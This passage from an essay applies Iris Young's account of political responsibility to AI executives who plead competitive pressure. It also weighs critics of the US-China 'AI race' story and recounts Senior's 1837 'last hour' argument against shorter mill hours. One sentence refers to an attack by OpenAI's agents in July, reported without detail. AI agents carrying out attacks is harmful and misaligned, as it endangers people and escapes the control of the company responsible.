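If everyone who takes part in an unjust process shares a duty, everyone seems to be responsible for everything. Young partly accepts this. She thinks people who see how much injustice exists ought to feel some anxiety, and that feeling overwhelmed is no reason to scale back moral claims. But she also gives people ways to work out where their own duty is greatest. In 2004 she named three: connection, power and privilege.

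Connection means starting with the institutions one belongs to. A student can ask where her university buys its sweatshirts, and campaigners persuaded some universities and retailers to identify the factories. Young warns that people may neglect a severe injustice because they have not noticed their link to it. She also warns against trying to cut the connection, because a person who stops buying a brand on her own changes nothing in the factory and still takes part in many similar processes.

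Young expects more from the decision-makers at Gap or Benetton than from a customer because they have more power, meaning the ability to influence the process. Workers' wages are often less than 6 per cent of a shirt's retail price. On a twenty-dollar shirt that is less than $1.20, so doubling the wage would add less than that much to the price if each firm in the chain passed on only the extra cost. A big retailer could probably manage that. But if a subcontractor who receives four dollars for the shirt doubled the wage alone, it would cost him up to 30 per cent of what he is paid.

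Privilege means benefiting from the structure. An American student has almost no power over a factory in Asia, but she gains from cheap clothes and could pay more without serious hardship, so she has more responsibility than someone who could not.

In *Responsibility for Justice*, her unfinished book published in 2011, Young keeps power and privilege and adds interest and collective ability. Risse (2011), in a review also titled *Responsibility for Justice*, explains that interest gives the victims themselves a responsibility to bring about change, because they have the most to gain from it. Collective ability is the capacity to mobilise people, for example through an existing union, church or student group. Connection is no longer on the list because it has become the basis of the whole theory, which Young now calls the social connection model. Connection determines who has political responsibility,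 and the four parameters determine how much.

Gunnemyr (2020), in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, disputes that basis, arguing that taking part in an unjust structure is neither necessary nor sufficient for political responsibility. A government that buys no clothes from a country's sweatshops, for instance, may still be able to do more about them than any shopper. Young could reply that such a government already takes part through trade and lending, but the more loosely she defines participation, the less it helps her theory distinguish those who are responsible from those who are not.

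### Ways of avoiding responsibility

Young borrows part of her definition of structure from Sartre. She uses his term "practico-inert" for the physical remains of past action, such as roads and buildings, that limit what people can do today. Earlier generations segregated American cities, for example, and their descendants still live in the neighbourhoods that resulted. McKeown explains in *Individuals as Agents of Justice* that Young's structures also include rules and norms, which constrain each person largely because everyone else behaves as though they do. People keep them going through routine conduct, mostly without thinking about it, and the combined result may be something nobody wanted.

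This kind of constraint is real for each person, but it depends on what all of them keep doing. An executive may be right that his rivals leave him little room, as long as he remembers that they say the same about him.

In the chapter "Avoiding Responsibility", Young discusses four ways people excuse themselves from acting against injustice. One is reification, as when people speak of the market as if it were the weather. Another is to deny any connection with the people who suffer, as the clothing brands did when campaigners first approached them. A third is to say one's immediate relationships take up all one's time and concern. The last is to say that acting against injustice is not one's job.

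Her 2004 article illustrates the last of these. A big retailer employs a spokeswoman to express concern about sweatshops and direct attention to distant subcontractors, a lawyer to check that every contract is legal, and a sales clerk to flatter customers. All of them do their jobs well, which is partly why the injustice continues. Nobody has the job of protecting workers who try to form a union in a hidden workshop.

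Denying a connection is usually inconsistent. Young, following the philosopher Onora O'Neill, argues that anyone who looks for low prices relies on the people who cut costs to provide them, and so cannot claim to have nothing to do with those people. She calls such denials bad faith, a term she takes from Sartre.

Reification matters most for the plea of compulsion because a true statement so easily leads to it. Nearly every owner of a small garment factory can truthfully say "I cannot change this market," but it is false that nobody can, since governments change markets by passing laws. An owner who moves from the first claim to the second is no longer just describing his own constraint but excusing everyone, including people who could act. Young's remedy is to identify the people involved. Once a retailer has to publish a factory's address, customers can see that particular people placed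 an order there and could have attached conditions to it.

### The head of an AI company

Young's theory covers the heads of leading AI companies only if the race involves a structural injustice. She says this exists when the combined effect of many actions puts large groups of people under a systematic threat of domination or deprivation, while giving others power over them or abundant resources. The AI race fits if rapid development endangers people who have no say in it while companies and their investors collect the gains. Amodei believes that speed is dangerous, so he accepts at least part of this description. An executive who thinks speed is harmless will reject it, but he also has no need to excuse himself by pointing to competition.

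Liability still comes first. Pressure from rivals might explain some of OpenAI's hurry before its agents' attack in July, but the company had to answer for the attack.

On Young's parameters, the head of such a company looks very different from the owner of a small garment factory. Amodei concedes that a leading company speeds up the whole field, so the connection is direct. He cannot set the industry's pace alone, but he has power over what his company builds and releases and whom it lets in to inspect. When he proposed a slower pace, the heads of several rivals answered almost at once. According to the research Young cites, the retailer Nordstrom had more than 50,000 contractors and subcontractors, and it is hard to imagine any of them getting such a response from the rest.

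Privilege, in Young's sense, includes being able to adapt to changed circumstances without serious deprivation. An executive whose company slipped from first place to third could easily adapt. His interests conflict, since he would suffer from a disaster like everyone else but would gain more than almost anyone from winning. Young expects powerful people to have more to gain from keeping things as they are, and says others should then press them to act. For an AI company, those others include its employees, who have more influence over their employer than most garment workers do.

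The two differ most in collective ability. There are only a handful of leading AI companies, their heads already talk to one another, and Altman thinks they could begin to coordinate now.

Suppose an executive is right that his company would lose its position if it slowed down alone. He is then not to blame for failing to do so. But by Young's standards, few private individuals have a heavier duty to help change the conditions that prevent it, and the more convincingly he describes those conditions, the clearer it is what he should work to change.

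Young leaves the choice of means open. An AI executive could admit outside evaluators, lobby for a law that binds his own company, or negotiate common limits with competitors. People may use this freedom to choose whatever is easiest for them, but Young also says that a responsibility aims at a result, so someone can follow every rule and still not have discharged it if a better result was feasible. Erck's *Taking responsibility responsibly* adds that people who set out to remedy an injustice should consider rival explanations of its cause and be able to say why they prefer their own. This seems particularly apt here, because an executive who blames the race on China will favour export controls, while one who blames investors will look at his own company, and each has a motive to choose the explanation that leaves him with less to do.

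### What happens to those who do nothing

In her foreword to Young's last book, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum objected that, in Erck's summary, someone who has a responsibility to help correct an injustice does wrong if she fails to, and others may then rightly blame her. Suppose an executive has a duty to work for common safety rules and ignores it for ten years. If responsibility only looks forward, all that anyone can tell him at the end is that he still has that duty.

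Barry and Ferracioli develop the same worry in three ways. Young says that people in a position to reduce an injustice have weighty reasons to do so, but her view seems to imply that those reasons are no weightier after years of neglect. Her view also gives people a poor incentive, because someone who expects their neglect not to count against them in twenty years loses little by waiting. It can also be unfair. They imagine a country that cannot afford to improve working conditions because it has wasted its money on its army, and ask whether its more prudent neighbours should have to pay a larger share just because they can.

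It would also be unfair among companies if duties depended only on present power. An AI company that had promised its investors so much that it could no longer accept delay would owe less than one that had kept its freedom. Defendants can lose the defence of duress through their own recklessness, and it would be odd if recklessness reduced a company's political responsibility.

Young has a partial answer. Risse reports that she allows people to criticise one another for doing too little, or for doing something useless or counterproductive. But criticising a person for neglecting a duty seems to differ from blaming him for it only in tone. Young could more easily answer by distinguishing blame for neglecting a duty from blame for causing the harm. A retailer who ignored the campaigners for ten years is guilty of neglect, though that does not make her guilty of locking a fire door in Manila.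 Russell (2026) defends a view like this. He describes political responsibility as a duty to supervise social life that falls especially on states and other powerful actors, and argues that failing in it can justify blame even where nobody is culpable for directly causing the injustice.

This answer drops the idea that political responsibility is mainly forward-looking, but it keeps Young's main aim of asking something of the shopper without accusing her of cruelty. It is also worse for the powerful than Young's original view, because even if compulsion excuses what they did each year, they may still be to blame for never having tried to reduce it.

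### Whether liability could do all the work

Barry and Ferracioli also doubt that Young needs a second kind of responsibility. They distinguish what someone is liable *to*, such as blame or the cost of repairs, from what makes that person liable, two questions she tends to conflate. A person can owe money towards putting something right without deserving blame. They also reject Young's claim that holding one agent liable tends to absolve others. If a factory owner keeps dangerous machines partly because a company demanded faster delivery at a lower price, both are liable when the machines injure someone.

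Young believed that agents are liable for a harm only if it would have been smaller, or would not have happened, had they acted differently. Hardly any single shopper meets that test. Barry and Ferracioli reply that lawyers widely reject the test. If Alice and Helen each light a fire big enough to burn down Tony's house, and the fires join and destroy it, both are liable, although the house would still have burned if only one of them had lit a fire.

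Their own test covers everyone who helps to sustain unjust rules, can find out about reforms that would reduce the harm, and can act on them without great sacrifice. Nearly every wealthy government meets these conditions, and the head of a large AI company probably does too, at least for easy steps such as supporting legislation. But the last condition brings back the plea of compulsion. An executive can say that slowing down would require a great sacrifice, and on their test that may excuse him from that step.

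The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because holding everyone who helps to sustain unjust rules liable, without blaming them, comes close to what Young calls political responsibility. But Young can assign duties even to the workers, who owe nobody compensation for their own exploitation. She can also ask more of a new buyer. A large retailer that started buying from Bangladesh last month has contributed almost nothing to conditions there, but it may have more influence over them than firms that have bought there for decades.

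In her 2024 book *With Power Comes Responsibility*, McKeown argues that Young's account fits only the structural injustices she calls pure, where everyone is constrained and nobody intends the result. Others are avoidable, because some agents have the power to change them and do not, and others are deliberate, because powerful agents keep them going for their own benefit. In both of these cases, McKeown thinks powerful agents bear moral responsibility and not just Young's forward-looking kind. The philosopher Alasia Nuti draws a similar line. As Marin explains in *Structural Responsibility* (2024), Nuti would blame powerful agents such as states, which have an inherent capacity to influence structures, but not ordinary individuals, whose contribution is negligible.

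Young does blame particular powerful agents, so she could accept much of this. But McKeown is right that Young's favourite examples make structural injustice look like something that just happens. Barry and Ferracioli make the same complaint about Sandy, a single mother Young invented to show that someone can end up close to homelessness without anyone wronging her. They object that politicians decided how much to spend on public housing and whether investors could leave flats empty.

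Under McKeown's categories, the plea of compulsion fully succeeds only if the injustice is pure. The categories are harder to apply when agents have power only by acting together. If five AI companies could slow the race by agreement and none could do it alone, the five together could avoid the race, yet each can truthfully say that it could not have avoided it alone. An executive in that position can fairly plead that he could not slow down alone, but he cannot use that plea to explain why he turned down the agreement.

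### Using the position one holds

Marin objects to Young's account of what people should do once they accept the duty. She argues that Young explains injustice by people's positions in a structure, but then describes them as acting like citizens at a public meeting, who persuade one another and organise with powers that anyone has. Marin thinks structures constrain people but also give each position its own powers, so someone who stays in a position while refusing to play the expected part can do something no outsider can. On her view, people's responsibility is to use those powers to disrupt their positions, and so the structure.

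Young attributes the student campaign's success to persuasion and to the organisations that already existed on campus. But Marin thinks the students were effective partly because the public saw them as respectable and knowledgeable, and because American universities had influence over suppliers through their place in the global economy.

Marin's version asks more of an executive than Young's seems to. An executive who publishes an essay calling for restraint but runs his company as before is doing roughly what a concerned citizen with a large audience would do. One who used his position would, for example, stop tying staff bonuses to beating a rival's release date, or write limits on speed into his contracts with investors. Only the head of the company can do these things, and rivals and investors would read them as a sign that the usual rules of the business had changed.

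There are two replies to Marin. Young had already said in 2004 that a person's position may require something different from its normal tasks, or something beyond them, so Marin is perhaps developing a point that Young only sketched. Disruption by one person can also fail badly if somebody else takes over, as Steinbeck's driver expected. Marin does say that ordinary people have power when they act *jointly* on the levers they hold, but then they again need to persuade others first.

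Marin also criticises privilege as a measure of responsibility, because receiving a benefit does not by itself make anyone better able to change the structure. Young would reply that privilege matters because the privileged can bear the burdens of change. Both points seem right, and the dispute does little to excuse an executive who has both power and privilege.

### A duty shared with the victims

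Young says that workers in sweatshops share political responsibility for ending them. Many readers will think this helps the owners. If everyone has the duty, including the people who suffer most, a powerful person can say that society must deal with the problem and wait for society to act. Young's criterion of interest strengthens this worry, because it applies most strongly to those with the least power.

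Young argues that people can share a duty without sharing it equally, and can have it without being at fault. She includes the workers because conditions are unlikely to improve unless they organise, and she adds that they usually succeed only when others who can support them do so. Including the workers does not reduce what the retailer owes. But Young's parameters should give more weight to what people risk by acting. A garment worker who joins a union may lose her job or be beaten, while an executive who supports a safety law risks some money, and this difference should count heavily in deciding what anyone may ask of them.

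There is also a good reason to include the victims among those who share responsibility. Godoy worries that wealthy consumers who take responsibility for distant workers without consulting them will act like their guardians. He cites a ban on child labour in farms and textile factories in the 1990s, backed by the International Labour Organization, which left many children without income overnight and drove some of them into sex work or more dangerous workplaces. Young wanted people with power to align their interests with those of the people who suffer the injustice. Godoy doubts that this can happen across borders without democratic institutions. A few AI executives who agreed among themselves on a safe pace might do better than if they raced each other, but they would still be deciding how much risk everyone else should bear.

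## Critics who say the AI race story serves those who tell it

Young grants that rivals do undercut the owner of a small garment factory, but many critics of the AI industry think its executives exaggerate the pressure they are under, especially from China. These critics attack the race story, which describes AI development as a contest, usually between the United States and China, with a decisive prize for whoever finishes first. They make three charges, often together: the story is false, it benefits the people who tell it, and it helps to create the race it describes.

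Suppose a gun dealer falsely tells each of two feuding neighbours that the other is buying rifles. He profits by selling a rifle to each, and his story becomes true. Either neighbour can now say with some justification that he has to keep his rifle because the other has one, but the dealer cannot use that excuse for having sold them. If one neighbour had been stockpiling rifles for years, the dealer could have made a sale to the other by telling the truth.

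*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews 62 academic publications on the "AI cold war" along with policy documents. It finds critics making three main charges: that Americans overstate China's abilities, that technology firms and defence contractors promote the story for their own ends, and that talk of a cold war may bring one about. These are separate claims, so each needs its own evidence.

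### Who told the story, and what they asked for

A 2026 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim, Yi-Ling Liu and Coleman Snell offers the fullest evidence that the AI race story benefits those who tell it. Liu, a journalist, previewed the study that May in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer. She traces American fears of losing to China to 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030.

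In the same year, according to a *New Yorker* report that Liu cites, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". That is only one person's opinion, but finding out what China is building is part of an intelligence service's job. Two years earlier, Altman had proposed his own Manhattan Project to Musk, with Google as the rival to beat.

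In 2018 the Senate questioned Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the personal data of millions of Facebook users. The scandal had nothing to do with China, but Zuckerberg warned of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies. He said that if America restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors".

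Defence suppliers used the same argument to ask for money. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI. Alex Karp, head of the software company Palantir, said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia would. Over roughly the same period, Palantir won defence contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale one worth $249 million, while the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Both firms gained, but these figures don't show that their warnings caused the spending. A Pentagon already worried about China might have bought the same software from firms that had kept quiet.

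In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made AI companies test their powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill that September, though not necessarily because of the China argument. The next year a campaign group with funding from Meta ran advertisements about the race with China, and its chief executive said that a patchwork of state AI laws would let China surge ahead.

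OpenAI's 2025 submission on Trump's AI Action Plan mentions China more than thirty times and invokes it to support every proposal. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's warning about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". OpenAI wanted faster construction of data centres, more use of AI in government, and looser copyright rules for training material. Competition with China justifies some of these requests better than others. If computing power decides the race, more data centres would help. The copyright argument also has some logic, because a Chinese developer may train without paying on books that an American one has to license, but OpenAI would want free books even without Chinese competition.

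*AI Arms Race 2.0*, by the AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the large technology firms, lists earlier uses of the race argument against a federal data protection law, a set of antitrust reforms in 2022 and an AI accountability bill. It adds that since about 2023 the race has brought firms investment and subsidies as well as protection from regulation. It also cites a report that OpenAI threatened to move abroad if the US government did not support it enough. That threat is hard to reconcile with a belief that the free world depends on American AI, unless OpenAI meant to move to an allied country.

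Liu's article discloses that Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funds the centre where she works. The foundation once gave OpenAI $30 million, has close links with Anthropic, and funded two of the research institutes that Liu says shaped the Biden administration's view of the race. If these ties had influenced the article, it would probably go easy on the foundation, but Liu names the foundation's role. A greater weakness than the funding is that Liu is reporting her own study, and that Hashim, one of her co-authors, edits Transformer.

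### One race, opposite conclusions

Those who tell the race story disagree about what winning requires. According to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025), Amodei said at an event in September 2025 that selling advanced chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, the head of the chipmaker AMD, answered that the most advanced chips should stay under export control but that there was an opportunity to spread American technology around the world. Senator Ted Cruz argued that beating China should take priority over regulation.

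In the table, the last column is an inference from each organisation's business.

| Who | What America must do to win | What the speaker would gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Keep advanced chips from China | Chinese rivals with less computing power |
| Nvidia | Share American technology with the world | More customers for its chips |
| Palantir and Scale AI | Spend more on military AI | Defence contracts |
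| OpenAI | Build data centres, buy AI for government, loosen copyright | Faster growth, a large customer, free training material |
| Meta's campaign group | Avoid separate state laws | Fewer rules to follow |

Anthropic and Nvidia cannot both be right about chip exports, yet each argues that the policy that suits its business also serves the national interest. This is better evidence of bias than any single speech, because the companies start from the same premise and reach conclusions that vary with their businesses. Their disagreement also counts against the cruder idea that the race story serves the whole industry. The AI Now Institute points out that export controls closed a huge market to American hardware companies and left Nvidia and Oracle deeply unhappy.

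A claim can still be true when the person making it profits from it. Vaccine manufacturers profit from warnings about measles, for example, and those warnings are true. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, says that officials are right to turn quickly to military and economic advantage when they discuss losing to China, since advanced AI will reshape everything from weapons to medicine. Palantir's contracts don't refute his argument, but they are a reason to stop relying on the company's word and look for better evidence.

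The argument from benefit can also be used against critics. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI, the head of Meta's campaign group said China was running a propaganda campaign against American data centres and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it". Beijing might well gain from a slower American industry, but that doesn't make Sanders wrong.

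Many people who tell the race story also seem to believe it. Liu allows for true believers, and He and Heeks report that some critics attribute the cold-war rhetoric partly to genuine belief. In January 2025 Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation with President Biden's top officials had come back to China. People who are only performing usually stop in private, although a briefing to journalists is not entirely private. Investments are weaker evidence of belief. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the survival of the free world was at stake, then started a hedge fund that reportedly manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. The fund stands to make money if companies build data centres, whether or not China is racing, so it shows only that he expected them to be built.

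An AI executive who sincerely believes in the race is not lying about it. Sincerity can also support the plea of compulsion, because a person who acts on a reasonable mistake usually has an excuse. But a mistake is harder to forgive in someone who could have checked it, and the head of a large AI company can pay people to read Chinese policy documents. Sartre's point about bad faith applies too, since people can sincerely believe something they have taken care not to examine.

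Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* accuses executives and officials of complete insincerity, calling the China threat "nothing more than a performative manipulation" by people who need to justify an unpopular industry. It cites polling that supports this motive, including a Gallup poll in which 71 per cent of Americans opposed data centres being built near them, but polls of Americans cannot establish what China is doing.

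### What China is trying to build

Liu's main evidence about China is its government's plans. The AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive of them, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through many industries, boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", which commits it to very little. In the *People's Daily*, the country's top economic planning body compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Even the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds less like a single great event.

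Published plans are weak evidence about secret ones. The United States did not announce the original Manhattan Project, and a government that hoped for a decisive weapon would have reason to talk publicly about factories instead. Liu's better argument is that Beijing has made no concerted effort to bring the country's computing power under central control. A serious state project to build AGI would need such control, which would probably be hard to hide.

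The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said that they want AGI. Liu answers that these companies invest a fraction of what Western laboratories do, and compares the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu raised with the $13 billion that Microsoft put into OpenAI. Choosing Zhipu favours Liu's argument, because Alibaba is much richer. The Brookings fellow Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that China was pursuing a different approach from America's. Reports that Chan cites put Alibaba's planned AI spending above $50 billion, which is a large sum but far less than the roughly $650 billion they give for America's big technology companies in 2026 alone.

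Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers are competing on other measures of progress, namely efficiency, adoption and physical integration (AI in machines), because of Beijing's policy and constraints on the industry. If Beijing prefers useful applications to AGI, the race story is wrong about its aims. If Chinese laboratories would pursue AGI but cannot get the chips, the story may be right about their aims, and the export controls may be working. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that with fewer advanced chips and less capital, it would make no sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on scale. That sounds sensible, but it leaves open what they would do with more chips.

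Scientific opinion is mixed as well. Zhu Songchun, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, both think that true AGI needs a body that can act in the physical world. Their doubts about large language models suggest that they would pursue AGI by a different method, not that they have no interest in it.

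Military rivalry is a separate matter, because the two countries can compete militarily without AGI. He and Heeks cite writers who say that the People's Liberation Army is shifting toward "intelligentized warfare" and that Chinese military experts call AI a focal point of competition between major powers. But a review of Chinese-language articles by military experts found that most of them saw significant barriers to using AI in the army and expected the United States to stay ahead.

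On this evidence, China's government is probably not in an all-out race for AGI, though China competes hard in AI and some of its companies want AGI. Graylin takes a similar view in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, writing that the competition and the risks are real but that key elements of the story need closer examination. An executive who says "Chinese companies are trying to catch us" therefore has stronger evidence than one who says that Beijing will stop at nothing to finish first.

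### Whether a lead would last

The race story also requires a lasting prize. The writers Roggeveen and Dan Wang doubted that AI offers one, comparing it with the atomic bomb. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), the law professors Arbel and Tokson try to explain why a lead in AI tends not to last. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI kept the method secret, but the release showed that the idea worked, and DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Rivals can also train on a model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic says that three Chinese companies did this with its models on an industrial scale, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

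If Arbel and Tokson are right, a laboratory that speeds up to escape a follower also helps the follower advance, so speeding up adds less safety than those who plead compulsion assume. They admit that some leads last. A few countries have led for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that make the most advanced chips, because copying those takes factories and practical know-how. They also concede that an American lead in AI is worth having, but they reject it as a reason to skip the weighing of costs and benefits that other technologies receive.

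The strongest counterexample, which they discuss, is an AI that improves itself so quickly that its owner's lead keeps growing. They reply that technologies usually bring diminishing returns, that shortages of hardware and electricity will slow the process, and that a follower will catch up once its own systems begin to improve themselves. These are reasons to doubt that one company could gain a decisive lead, but they aren't measurements. Amodei wrote a few months later that AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, so nobody can yet rule out such a lead.

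Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, shares the doubt. The subtitle of his Foreign Affairs article, *The Myth of the AI Race*, states that neither America nor China can achieve true dominance in technology. His view does not prove the point, but it is harder to attribute to hostility towards the American military.

### Racing without China

Defenders also reply that American firms would race each other even if China did nothing. Critics largely agree. The historian Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the superpowers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) claims more bluntly that the story of a US–China race began as a fiction and in significant regards remains one, and that the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

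This reply preserves part of the executives' plea, because OpenAI can still say that Anthropic and Google are close behind it without mentioning China. But it weakens their case against regulation, because the United States can bind all its companies at once, as the British parliament bound the mill owners. Executives who oppose a national law because of competition must therefore appeal to the race with China. Their argument also depends on the American lead being small, which is an empirical question.

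Competition is an especially weak excuse for officials if the race is mostly between companies under their jurisdiction, because they then have much more power to slow it than they suggest. The AI Now Institute says that talk of AGI makes the technology seem inevitable by implying that if one company doesn't achieve it, another will, and that this gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands". A minister who uses this excuse is repeating the replaceability argument on behalf of an industry he could regulate.

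### The missile gap

Americans have been wrong about a race before. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, officials, journalists and politicians warned of a "missile gap", a coming Soviet lead in missiles that could reach the United States. John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960. By the end of 1961, satellite photographs had helped show that the Soviet Union had very few such missiles and that the United States was ahead. A writer quoted by He and Heeks says that inflated estimates led officials to base policy on this gap and an earlier "bomber gap", both of which "were later proved to be fictional".

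All three charges fit the missile gap to some extent. The United States was not behind in missiles, though its rivalry with the Soviet Union was real. The story helped Kennedy, the air force and the companies that built missiles, but many of the people who told it believed it, partly because the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his missiles. The United States then built a large missile force, and the Soviet Union built one later in the 1960s. Historians disagree about how much the American buildup caused the Soviet one.

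The parallel with AI is imperfect. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, recall that within days of the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025, Senator Chuck Schumer told the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". (This is Shuxian Liu, not the author of the Transformer article.) Much of the literature that He and Heeks reviewed had argued that Americans exaggerated China's abilities, but R1 made that argument look weaker by performing about as well as some leading American models. Satellites can also photograph missiles but not a laboratory's progress towards AGI, so nobody should expect a moment like 1961 that settles the question.

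The precedent is more useful for judging the people involved. An official who ordered missiles in 1958 on the best estimates available had a good excuse, even though the estimates were wrong. An official who later saw better evidence but kept repeating the old figures had a much weaker excuse. AI executives and officials should likewise expect questions about what evidence they had about China, when they had it, and whether it changed what they said.

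### How the story can come true

Arbel and Tokson call the race a possible "hyperstition", a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires. International relations scholars call this mechanism the security dilemma, in which each state sees the other's precautions as a threat and responds with its own. Verity Harding, who directs a Cambridge University project on AI and geopolitics and once led policy at DeepMind, likewise calls the arms-race framing "a self-fulfilling prophecy" in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. She suggests that leaders study the diplomacy of the space race, which turned a dangerous rivalry into one with rules.

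American statements about AI could easily alarm Beijing. In a 2024 essay, Amodei proposed that democracies work together to build AI quickly while denying their rivals key chips. Authoritarian countries could then become democratic and share the economic benefits, or face a military that AI had made superior. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, has said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (an AI not doing what people want). A Chinese planner who read either statement could reasonably conclude that China needed powerful AI soon.

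There is much less evidence that this has happened. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published its Action Plan, which opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant pointed out that this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. One scholar whom He and Heeks cite thinks that China's government, partly in response to American rhetoric, presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local officials and companies. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) claims only that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold. It quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that American-associated actors have built and promoted the story almost entirely by themselves.

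Some facts count against this criticism. In 2017, before most of the American speeches that critics quote, China published its ambition to be a world leader in AI, so it did not need Silicon Valley to interest it in the technology. The story has not made diplomacy impossible either. Liu and Widder wrote in November 2026 that Trump and Xi Jinping were about to meet in Shenzhen and would probably continue their talks on AI.

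If the story helps create a race, the plea of compulsion becomes true but less useful as an excuse, as it did for Sartre's settlers. A person who spent years telling Washington that China was racing, to win contracts or defeat a safety bill, would be partly responsible for the pressure, much as the gun dealer is partly responsible for the rifles. His share would depend on how much his words influenced either government and how carefully he had checked them. An engineer who founds an AI company in 2026, having never testified or paid for an advertisement, could cite the same race with a clearer conscience. She would still need to show that she had no better option than to join it.

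## How much room compelled actors have had

Anyone who pleads compulsion, including the engineer who joins the AI race, would have to show that their better options were closed. That is partly a question of fact. An actor's room for manoeuvre is how far it could have acted differently without losing its position. It is hard to measure because the alternative rarely happens. Occasionally, though, a parliament imposes a change that owners said would ruin them, or an accident forces a company to stop for a while, and people can then compare the forecast with the result.

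### The last hour of the mill day

In the spring of 1837 the Oxford economist Nassau Senior toured the cotton mills around Manchester. The law already limited mills that employed anyone under eighteen, as nearly all did, to 69 hours a week, an average of eleven and a half a day. Reformers wanted a ten-hour day. In *Letters on the Factory Act* (1837), Senior told the President of the Board of Trade that a mill's whole net profit came from its last hour, so a ten-hour day would leave the owners with no profit.

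Senior imagined an owner who invests £100,000. The mill and its machines take £80,000, and the other £20,000 buys cotton and coal and pays wages. The mill turns out goods worth £115,000 a year. He divided the working day into twenty-three half-hours, so that each accounts for £5,000 of the year's sales. Twenty of them replace the £100,000 of capital, and one more pays for machines that wear out or go out of date. The last two bring in £10,000, a net profit of 10 per cent. By this reasoning, if the mill closes an hour earlier, the profit is gone, and if it closes an hour and a half earlier, the owner cannot even renew his machines.

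Senior subtracted an hour's sales from the mill owner's income but did not reduce the owner's bill for materials, even though a mill that closes an hour earlier does not have to buy the cotton it would have spun in that hour. DeLong, in *Senior's 'last hour'* (1986), calls this an analytical blunder.

On Senior's own figures, the longer day would have raised the profit from £10,000 to about £12,000, though he expected it to more than double. He wrote that an owner who wanted to run for thirteen hours would have to add about £2,600 to the £20,000 to buy more materials. He also said that the £20,000 comes back through sales and is spent again every two months or so, about five times a year. The extra £2,600 would therefore cost the owner about £13,000 over the year, against extra sales of £15,000.

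The table applies the same correction to a ten-hour day. Senior did not separate wages from materials, so the £10,000 for wages is the figure Marx assumed when he attacked the argument. The last column shows the result if the owner still pays the full wage for the shorter day.

| Per year | 11½ hours | 10 hours, Senior's method | 10 hours, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | £115,000 | £100,000 | £100,000 |
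| Cotton, coal and other materials | £90,000 | £90,000 | £78,300 |
| Wages | £10,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| Renewing the machines | £5,000 | £5,000 | £5,000 |
| Net profit | £10,000 | loss of £5,000 | £6,700 |

Profit falls by a third, to 6.7 per cent of the capital, but that is not far below 7.5 per cent, the lowest estimate of the usual profit that Senior reports.

The result depends on the wage bill. With wages of £30,000 the profit would be about £4,100, and with wages above roughly £62,000 it would disappear, unless pay fell with the hours. Even with the lower wage bill, a mill that sold its goods more cheaply and made only 2 per cent to begin with would have made a small loss. So some owners could truthfully have said that a ten-hour day would ruin them, but Senior made that claim about a typical mill.

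Critics at the time saw that Senior's argument was wrong but disagreed about why. The Spectator's *Mr. Senior's Golden Tooth* (1844) accused him of making the owner replace his whole mill every year. Its own version of the accounts gives the owner a profit of £86,000, which it admitted was extravagant. Its mistake was to count the £20,000 for cotton and wages only once, although the owner spends it about five times. Marx argued more soundly that spinners add value in every hour they work and never spend part of the day earning back the cotton, so a shorter day reduces the profit without abolishing it. But he also made a slip, giving four and three-quarter hours of unpaid work in a ten-hour day where his own figures give four and a quarter.

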